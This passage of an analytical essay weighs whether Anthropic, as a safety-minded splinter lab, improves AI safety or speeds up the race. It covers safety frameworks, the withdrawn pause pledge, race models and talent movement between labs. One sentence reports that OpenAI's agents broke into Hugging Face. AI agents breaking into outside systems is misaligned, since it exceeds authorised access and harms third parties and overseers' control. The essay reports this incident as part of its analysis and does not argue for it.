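Amodei thinks a safety company would be far less useful if it avoided adding to the race by studying models that others build. He argues that researchers need powerful models to learn how powerful models go wrong. He compares alignment work on the models of 2023 with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

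The comparison counts against Anthropic's early years. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, the company was helping to advance the field before it could learn most of what it had set out to learn. Anthropic also spent those years on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which softens this criticism a little. Amodei told CFR that this work had no commercial value for about four years and that the company published all of it. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had safety teams and strong models, so the founders could have done at least some of this research without a new company.

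Competing at the frontier brings a kind of influence that outside critics lack. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, reports that OpenAI's board approached Amodei during the 2023 crisis about merging the two companies, hoping to persuade him to replace Altman. The idea didn't get far, but the directors would probably not have sought him for the job if he had only written a memo criticizing the company.

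### How rivals are supposed to learn

In Amodei's theory, which he calls the race to the top, companies adopt one another's good practices because those practices attract people. The feared alternative is a race to the bottom, in which companies drop safeguards to keep up with each other. He told Fridman that it is "incredibly unproductive" to argue with somebody else's vision, and that a rival who does better changes a company more than a subordinate who objects.

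Amodei's November essay describes how this works in recruitment. Many candidates join because Anthropic is known for some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. In the Bloomberg interview, he added that a company may also adopt a practice grudgingly, because it would look bad without it.

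The mechanism is plausible, since labs compete hard for researchers and want to know why they lose them. But Amodei is the only source for it, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Candidates who chose a job because it paid more may give a more flattering reason. A competitor can also appear to adopt a practice without really doing so, although Amodei thinks researchers are sophisticated enough to notice.

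Whether a lab copies a safety practice probably also depends on how much it would have to give up. A lab that loses a few job candidates because it has no safety policy can write one, but it won't stop training its best model to win them back. The race to the top is therefore likely to spread documents, tests and filters much more easily than delays.

The strategy works best for a leading company, which can push other companies harder to improve, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that Anthropic's record justifies it despite many mistakes.

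He has called Anthropic a "clean experiment" in a different way of doing things. It is an experiment only in a loose sense, because comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't show whether founding Anthropic helped. That would require comparing the present world with one in which its founders had stayed at OpenAI or worked elsewhere.

### Whether rivals copied the safety framework

The best-documented test concerns safety frameworks, the policies that tie a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, with levels modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to add stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't do so. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness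 Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for the race to the top, because both rivals adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took about three months, but DeepMind took eight. Amodei overstated the response when he told CFR that "the other companies all followed suit" within months, because he had told Fridman in November 2024 that some companies still had no such policy. Even so, the idea spread widely. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies with similar frameworks by early 2026, and write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on the idea.

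The order of publication can't prove that Anthropic caused all this, because the companies had other reasons to act. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with the non-profit METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the basic idea. In *We're Not Ready*, he described working for months to get such policies adopted, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. If the same people took the same proposal to several companies, those companies could have adopted it one after another without the first influencing the rest.

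Governments were also pressing labs to publish safety policies. Britain asked the leading labs to do so before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced in late October that it was working on one. DeepMind published its framework four days before a summit in Seoul where sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. Researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had also written a joint paper in May 2023 on testing models for extreme risks, so the ideas were already circulating among the labs.

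Most likely, METR and Karnofsky supplied the idea, governments set deadlines, and Anthropic gave other labs a finished document to imitate and made it more awkward not to have one. Anthropic probably deserves credit for getting frameworks written sooner and for much of their shape, but some would likely have been written without it.

Amodei told Fridman that when Anthropic published its policy, individuals at other companies pushed harder for something similar. If so, Anthropic's example worked partly through people who had stayed at its rivals and were willing to argue. A careful competitor would then be much less useful if all the careful people in the industry had joined it.

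### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its policy now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to taking the industry-wide steps alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats a TIME quote from one executive, who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if the company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

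The promise always had exceptions, and Williams and Freund trace how they grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version of its policy, from October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. Companies that watch each other's policies can copy exceptions as easily as rules, though OpenAI may have arrived at this one independently.

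Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, defends it on its merits. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do that within about two years except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the business so severely that the effect would be the same. He also found the danger thresholds much vaguer than he had expected. Nine months after Anthropic introduced its stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons, it still could not show whether the risk was low or high, despite a large randomised trial. Pausing on such evidence might only persuade people that the company was raising a false alarm. He also argues that a company that must halt when it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it.

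These are good arguments against the old policy, but they don't excuse the impression Anthropic had given, for which Karnofsky accepts the company is responsible. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces an exchange in which Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and scolded him for not reading them. Oliver Habryka, a longtime participant in AI safety debates, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz recalls a similar earlier episode, in which many people understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and some made major life decisions partly because of it. Anthropic later did advance the frontier, and its defenders replied that it had never promised not to.

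Mowshowitz and Habryka still think it better to withdraw an unworkable promise openly than to break it quietly. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing protections, began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding similar reports.

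Anthropic concedes in the July version that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the promise had required it to stop. This does little to support the claim that a careful lab will stay careful under commercial pressure, at least where being careful means falling behind. Amodei had anticipated the problem in 2024, when he told Fridman that nobody should rely on AI companies to follow voluntary plans without outside oversight, though he hoped that Anthropic would follow its own.

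In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can hardly check that assurance, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe. The 2023 policy was flawed, but anyone could read it and ask whether Anthropic had met its terms.

The episode also shows how a reputation for caution can attract people who later feel misled. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered Anthropic more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Amodei's recruitment theory relies on choices like this. Coxon resigned within months, saying that Anthropic's efforts were genuine but that no company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

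### Money that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic has made several decisions that hurt its business, but it has a weaker record of keeping promises that would do so. Amodei told CFR that it held back the first version of Claude for about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The summary published with his Bloomberg interview says Anthropic later cut off access to its models in China and, at some commercial cost, withheld its Mythos model from public release because of the danger of cyberattacks. Amodei says the China decision lost it several hundred million dollars when that was a significant part of its revenue. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms, lost the right to do business with it as a result, and sued the government.

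The figures are Amodei's own, and some of these decisions also improved the company's reputation or fitted his political views. But a business that cared only about revenue would probably not have made all of them. Mowshowitz is more hopeful that a lab will take a particular stand today than that it will keep a promise to take one later.

Anthropic stayed at the frontier despite these decisions. Its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so it could afford to turn some customers away. Karpf believes Amodei's concern about AI is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

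Amodei says Anthropic chose its business model to limit such conflicts. Companies profit from consumer apps by holding people's attention, so Anthropic concentrated on selling to other businesses, which value trust. The choice may well spare Anthropic some temptations, but it doesn't slow the race, because business customers also want the most capable model, and Amodei calls model quality the most important thing in keeping them.

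Anthropic's growth also puts pressure on its culture. The company had nearly 1,000 employees in November 2024 and more than five times as many two years later. Amodei told Bloomberg that he spends perhaps half his time talking to staff about culture, because people who arrive from big technology firms will otherwise work as they did there. By the time of the interview, he and his sister considered this possibly their top priority.

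### Who can hold the company to its aims

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, its founders kept control alongside the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can choose most of the board. Under the current safety policy, the board and the trust must both approve Anthropic's risk report if the company decides to proceed partly because its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force the release of a model that the founders and the trust thought too dangerous.

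But Anthropic dropped its pledge because of competitors, months before it had public shareholders. Voting rights don't remove the pressure to keep up with rivals' models. They also leave the decision with founders who have great fortunes in the company's shares. Mowshowitz sees little reason to put much faith in the trust, given its membership and Anthropic's record so far.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September could provide a different check. By November he had reported that they had begun work and that the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This is arguably another example of the race to the top, and it took only weeks, although the summer's break-ins had also given the government its own reasons to recommend such steps.

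Karpf doubts that the evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in banks, whereas Anthropic invited these evaluators in. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects evaluators who earn much less for similar work to eventually apply for them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which failed to stop the fraud there. A law that guaranteed access and funding would answer much of this criticism, and Amodei now wants legislation requiring embedded evaluators.

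### OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and the non-profits

OpenAI's founders had used a similar argument five years before Anthropic's. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. They and their co-founders set OpenAI up as a non-profit to free it from having to make money. By 2019 it wanted more computing power than donors would pay for, so it created a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

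The people who founded Anthropic left OpenAI less than two years after that. By then, OpenAI's critics saw it as the careless leader, much as its founders had seen Google. This history suggests that good intentions and an unusual legal form only weakly protect a lab's aims once it needs billions of dollars for computing. It doesn't prove that Anthropic will go the same way, since Anthropic has kept more of its original aims than OpenAI's critics think OpenAI did.

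Ilya Sutskever tried to remove that pressure when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it would have no customers or product deadlines. It still needed investors, who valued it at $32 billion in April 2025 and presumably expect a return. It would also face great pressure if a competitor seemed about to finish first.

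Another drawback of its secrecy is that rivals have hardly anything to copy. A company that publishes little and sells nothing has to reduce the risk almost entirely through what it builds itself. Sutskever said in November 2025 that he might change the plan and release something earlier, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

A non-profit that builds no frontier models, such as METR, avoids most of these problems because it adds no competitor to the race and has no model to sell. METR also helped produce the idea for which Anthropic claims most credit. But it depends on the labs for access. The blogger SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

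A non-profit also needs a company to adopt its proposals. METR needed a lab willing to go first, and in 2023 that lab was Anthropic. OpenAI or DeepMind might have adopted METR's proposal a little later, particularly with governments asking, but the non-profit route's best-known success relied on a splinter lab.

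## Whether a new lab speeds up the race

Anthropic's founders created a partner for METR, but their lab also competes with OpenAI and Google. A new competitor can lead established labs to build dangerous systems sooner and take fewer precautions. Amodei admits that a leading lab accelerates the field, so the disagreement is about how much Anthropic has accelerated it and whether its good influence made up for that.

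### A race that rewards carelessness

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how competition between teams to build the first powerful AI erodes precautions. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, teams differ so much in capability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

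A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, all *n* of them choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. To find *s*, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

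1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning gives it *s* on average and losing gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is worth *se* more. The gain is therefore *ε* × *se*/*μ*.
2. It would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The loss is *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. Since safety can't exceed 1, this gives:

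s = min(1, μ/(ne))

With *μ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. A third team lowers everyone's safety to 1.5/3 = 0.5 and doubles the chance of disaster to 50%. If *e* is 0.5, two or three teams would choose complete safety, but a fourth would lower everyone's safety to 0.75.

The harm a new lab does depends heavily on how much the teams mind losing to one another (*e*). This is a concern for splinter labs, because people who leave a company in anger are likely to mind losing to it. Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders before they had a product to sell, so *e* between the two companies was probably high from the start.

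### When teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader gives up just enough safety to make it pointless for the runner-up to cut corners, and in a close race that is nearly all of it. With *μ* = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

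| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 3 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 3 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 63% | 33% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 63% | 30% | 40% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and adding a third team never makes it safer. However, the paper finds that extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than in this example. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

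Frontier labs know a good deal about one another, since anyone can test the models they release. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut more corners when they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how far a small lead settles who wins. In *Racing to the Precipice*, any lead guarantees victory, but a real lab that is a month behind can still win customers with its next model, so this knowledge may do less harm than the table suggests.

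### A newcomer that never cuts corners

Anthropic's supporters could object that every team in this model is equally willing to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a newcomer that values safety more, but one is easy to add under their assumptions. Suppose a third team that always keeps its safety at 1 joins the two ordinary teams with *μ* = 1.5, *e* = 1 and no information.

The ordinary teams now have one more rival to beat, so they lower their safety from 0.75 to about 0.64. The careful team wins only about 15% of the time because its precautions slow it down. The chance of disaster is about 31% (0.85 × 0.36). That is well below the 50% with an ordinary third team, but above the 25% with no newcomer.

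The model also leaves out imitation, which could reverse this result. If the careful team's example led the other two to keep their safety at 0.70 instead of 0.64, the chance of disaster would fall back to about 25%, and anything above 0.70 would be a net gain. A regulation that the newcomer helped to pass could have the same effect. Amodei's race to the top is a bet that this kind of influence outweighs the extra competition, and in this example a small influence would be enough.

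The model has no calendar, however. It shows when teams take fewer precautions, but it can't show whether powerful AI arrives earlier.

### Newer models that include speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect building human-level AI to leave them worse off. In a summary published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

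In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses illustrative numbers to estimate how the number of labs affects the race. Gan models a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

| Competing labs | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
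|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The middle row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition to fit them. The other rows show how the labs' incentives would change from there. They leave out any extra danger from having another lab's systems in the world, so they may understate the risk a newcomer adds. They also fix safety research at 5% of computing power, which rules out a newcomer that does much more of it.

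Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about careful firms. If a company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and a government project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect. In Gan's main example, the effect is limited. If one of three labs cut its capabilities research almost to nothing, the others would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three labs would lower that chance to 6%.

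A splinter lab that competes for the lead has made no commitment to go slowly, and any commitment it makes later will be harder to believe because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a lab's belief in its own carefulness can make matters worse. Tan calls the extra reason to win a "saviour premium":

premium = D × (own chance of safe AI − rival's chance of safe AI)

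Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 and a catastrophe would mean a loss, *D*, of 1,000. If a lab thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 85%, it gains another 50 by winning, because it expects its win to lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If the lab comes to believe a catastrophe would be twice as bad, that extra gain doubles to 100. For the same gap in safety, then, the labs that most fear a catastrophe have the most reason to hurry.

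This resembles the motive that Jacob Coxon attributed to his colleagues at Anthropic. Amodei rejects that aim, writing that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Putting a premium on being first isn't always a mistake, because it lowers the risk when a careful lab does it and a more careless rival would otherwise deploy its system. But several labs may each believe they are the careful one, and haste can eliminate the safety advantage that justified it.

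Tan also concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing, because both leader and follower would suffer it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, and danger arises only when capabilities run ahead of safety research. The firms race when danger is low, and may race or slow down together when it is intermediate. When danger is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

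The disagreement comes from how a rival responds when a firm waits. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so waiting protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival also has reason to stop once it has caught up. They find that slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best AI models for a while, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see inside labs. Their model has only two firms, and a third would presumably make this kind of restraint more fragile, since each firm would have another competitor to watch.

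Some competition may improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other businesses. Unsafe AI costs those businesses money, so they pay more for safer AI, and competition among them generally leads the AI company to invest more in safety. That supports Anthropic's decision to sell mainly to businesses. But the paper models competition among customers, not among AI labs, and a customer has little reason to pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would hit its competitors just as hard.

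### How Claude may have hurried ChatGPT

In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. How volunteers play a simple game is a poor guide to how chief executives act, but a similar reaction may have started the commercial AI boom.

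Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided to keep testing it internally because he feared that a release would set off a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, though Amodei has since put the gap at about six months. Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. In an interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said that releasing it earlier could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks.

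Anthropic may have helped to start the race without releasing anything. OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, according to a Reuters report printed in Daily Sabah. Four people familiar with the matter said that Sam Altman immediately told staff to speed up a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. One commenter on an AI safety forum guesses, with about 30% confidence, that someone connected with OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

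If the Reuters account is right, holding Claude back didn't prevent the reaction Amodei feared, because OpenAI was responding to a product it expected. A lab that withholds a model can't easily stop competitors from finding out that the model exists.

Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably have released a good chatbot within a few months anyway. Nobody can build a system like ChatGPT from nothing in two weeks, so OpenAI must already have had the underlying model, and it released the stronger GPT-4 the following March, the same month Claude came out. But ChatGPT set off a frenzy of investment, so releasing it a few months early also brought forward the money for chips and staff.

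ChatGPT's early launch may also have done some good. Perrigo notes that it alerted regulators to risks Amodei had worried about for years. If powerful AI was coming anyway, legislators were better off learning about it from a weak chatbot in 2022 than from a much stronger one later. Amodei suspects that withholding Claude was right but told Perrigo that the decision was "not totally clear-cut".

### How Anthropic caught up

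Anthropic was at first the smallest, youngest and worst-funded of the frontier labs. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable AI system then available to the public, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Some early supporters had expected the company to stay behind the frontier.

The cost of training frontier models made it hard for Anthropic to stay second. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion in 2024, and on that trend the next generation would cost $10 billion. A safety company that needs to study the most powerful models has to pay for them, and investors and customers have more reason to pay a leader than a follower. Anthropic had raised over $7 billion by then, from investors including Amazon and Google.

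By February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models almost simultaneously. OpenAI launched a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, less than an hour after Anthropic's release (Tech Brew, 2026). Fortune (2026) described it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as "dueling releases". The timing shows how closely the labs watched each other, but it doesn't prove that they developed the models any faster, since OpenAI must have trained its model before Anthropic's release. At most, competition might have shortened the final weeks of testing.

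The products are better evidence of acceleration. OpenAI emphasised that its coding model had largely written itself, and Anthropic had made the same boast about its Cowork product weeks earlier. Better coding tools help AI companies build the next generation of AI, and that feedback is one of the two reasons Amodei gave in September for wanting to slow down. A careful lab that competes to sell the best coding model therefore helps speed up the process it fears, at other companies as well as its own.

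### Faster releases after the calls to slow down

The releases of autumn 2026 show no sign of the slower pace that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed in September. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 nine days earlier. The research group Epoch AI gave Fable a record 174 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, five above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the jump equaled roughly four months of progress at that rate. By 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable's score.

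These releases don't show that the executives were insincere, since Amodei's proposed limits on speed depended on other labs agreeing to them. Labs had presumably begun work on some of the autumn's models before September. They had also shown some restraint. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But record scores followed the pause, so the race had hardly slowed.

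In the Harris School of Public Policy summary, Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A firm in that position would call for a slowdown and keep racing until it got one. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Karpf is more suspicious, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

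The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not change this incentive. Gan estimates that if the accord's audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. The labs would take computing power from their customers and put even more into capabilities. If they used the same share for safety but also followed a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

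### What would have happened without Anthropic

The best argument that Anthropic did little to speed up AI is that other companies already had the means to advance it in 2021. OpenAI had GPT-3 and Microsoft's backing. Google had its own AI chips, far more money and a chatbot called LaMDA, which it announced that year but kept from the public. The evidence for the scaling hypothesis was public, so any rich company could act on it. Perrigo observed that by 2024 Google, Microsoft and Amazon were all training their own models with much more cash than Anthropic had.

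Anthropic had no public product when ChatGPT appeared, and it trailed OpenAI for more than a year afterwards. It may have slowed OpenAI at first by taking away people who had built GPT-3. Some of the money it raised would probably have gone to other AI projects otherwise. If one removes only Claude Fable 5.2 from the record of November 2026, an OpenAI model reaches about the same score eight days later.

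This argument is strong for the years up to 2023, when Anthropic's main contribution to the race was probably to bring ChatGPT forward by a few months. Even that claim rests on one report with unnamed sources. The argument is weaker for the years since. The eight-day comparison treats OpenAI's speed as fixed, but the concern is that OpenAI works faster because Anthropic is so close. Anthropic also surpassed its rivals in coding, where progress feeds back into AI research.

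The later effect depends on who would have taken Anthropic's place. On Gan's figures, removing one of three leading labs would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 28, while removing one of four would add only about three months. If xAI or Meta would have caught up, removing Anthropic might have changed very little. But neither had Anthropic's success with business customers, so it seems more likely that OpenAI and Google would have faced somewhat less pressure, and that Anthropic is now speeding up the race more than it did in its early years.

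A new careful lab will hardly speed up its rivals while it trails them, but they will also have less reason to copy its safety practices. Its founders should therefore expect to start speeding up the race at about the time their influence becomes useful. Anthropic showed restraint in 2022, but it had 50 employees and no customers to lose, so this is weak evidence of how a new lab will behave once it has that influence.

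## What departures do to talent and to the lab left behind

A new lab has to recruit most of its early researchers from competing labs, and the safety-minded ones who join no longer argue for caution at their old labs. How much good a departure does therefore depends partly on who stays and who applies for the vacant job.

### Who takes the jobs that others refuse

If people who object to a kind of work avoid it, the people who do it will tend to be those who object less. Economists call this sorting. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) first looked for it in Swiss wages. They asked people to rate how immoral it is to work in various industries, including weapons and tobacco, and compared the ratings with pay from 2010 to 2016. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more, depending on the set of industries and who rated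 them, after allowing for factors such as workers' age and experience. Such industries might pay more for other reasons, so they also ran two experiments in Zurich.

In the first experiment, 240 participants played a dice game in which they could lie for money at the expense of another player and a UNICEF fund for malaria treatment. The 66 who lied to gain money counted as less concerned about morality, and the other 174 as more concerned. Groups of six then competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising strangers. The advice was harmless in some groups, while in others the job was to falsely recommend the one option in ten that would make the stranger lose money and UNICEF lose a treatment.

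Almost everyone bid for the harmless job. The less concerned participants bid for the dishonest job 91% of the time, and the more concerned 62% of the time. The dishonest job paid about 2.60 Swiss francs more per round on average, and this pay gap lasted even though those who refused the job could see what the others were earning.

The second experiment, with 354 participants, came closer to the position of a researcher who expects the lab to replace her. The harmful job was to pick a false statement about gun deaths for Americans to read and to move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. A computer did any job that no participant wanted at an acceptable wage, so refusing did not prevent the harm. Anyone who took the job could give up 0.20 francs to reduce the amount moved. Someone who cared only about results therefore had good reason to take the job and reduce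 the harm.

The more concerned participants still bid less often (79% of the time, against 97%) and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to get the job. In another version, where the work benefited the gun-safety charity, Schneider and colleagues found no significant gap. The participants faced a small version of George's choice, and some of them declined the work, as Williams thought George was entitled to do.

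Across the harmful and beneficial versions, the more concerned workers gave up money to improve the result 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the less concerned, so a refusal tended to pass the job to someone less likely to make that sacrifice. But workers in the harmful job made it about twice as often as workers in the beneficial one, which the economists had not predicted. Higher wages may partly explain this, and some people may have wanted to make up for what they were doing. People who accept work that others refuse therefore aren't necessarily indifferent to the harm it does.

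The stakes in the experiments were small, and honesty about dice differs from worry about AI. Lab salaries can't show whether sorting is happening either, since scarce skills would make them high anyway. Still, the experiments reveal a drawback to Ellen's hope that lab jobs will become less respectable. If that happens, labs may have to pay more and may find fewer recruits, but those recruits will probably mind the danger less. Many worried people now see a job at a careful lab as the responsible choice, so sorting may happen mainly between labs.

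### Where researchers have been moving

The published figures on movement between labs cover researchers and engineers in general, not safety staff. The most recent come from Zeki Data, a company that uses public information to track 20,900 such people at ten firms. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 22 of them for every one it lost, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in summer 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

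These ratios reflect a lab's growth as much as its staff's loyalty. If two labs of 100 people each lose ten, the one that hires 220 has a ratio of 22 and the one that hires 20 has a ratio of 2. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering workforce has grown by 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so some of the difference between their ratios comes from hiring.

Older figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire also favour Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2025 engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire (2025) also found that, among people hired at least two years earlier, 80% had stayed for two years at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. The retention figures are easier to interpret than the ratios, which also depend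 on company size because a bigger company has more people who could leave.

Safety concerns don't explain all of these departures. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan other reasons: rivals' cash offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and shares in companies about to go public. Some researchers had joined to do open-ended science and found themselves building products. Safety may have mattered to a few of those who left, but we can't tell from the figures how many.

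People also move in the other direction. Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, left Anthropic for OpenAI. A splinter lab can lose staff to the lab it came from, as Thinking Machines did in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that several people were leaving and that at least one researcher, Lia Guy, was going to OpenAI. Barret Zoph, who had left OpenAI on the same day as Mira Murati in 2024, also returned there.

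### One careful lab or several

Joe Carlsmith worried that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety people. Whether he is right depends on how quickly the value of each additional safety person falls as a lab hires more, and on which lab is likely to build a dangerous system first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 careful people can work at lab A or lab B, and that only the lab that gets there first can cause a catastrophe. Let the protection they give a lab equal the square root of their number. The first person then adds 1 unit and the hundredth adds only 0.05. If *n* of them work at A, and *p* is the chance that A gets there first:

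expected protection = p√n + (1 − p)√(100 − n)

| Chance that A is first | All 100 at A | 50 at each lab | Best division (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
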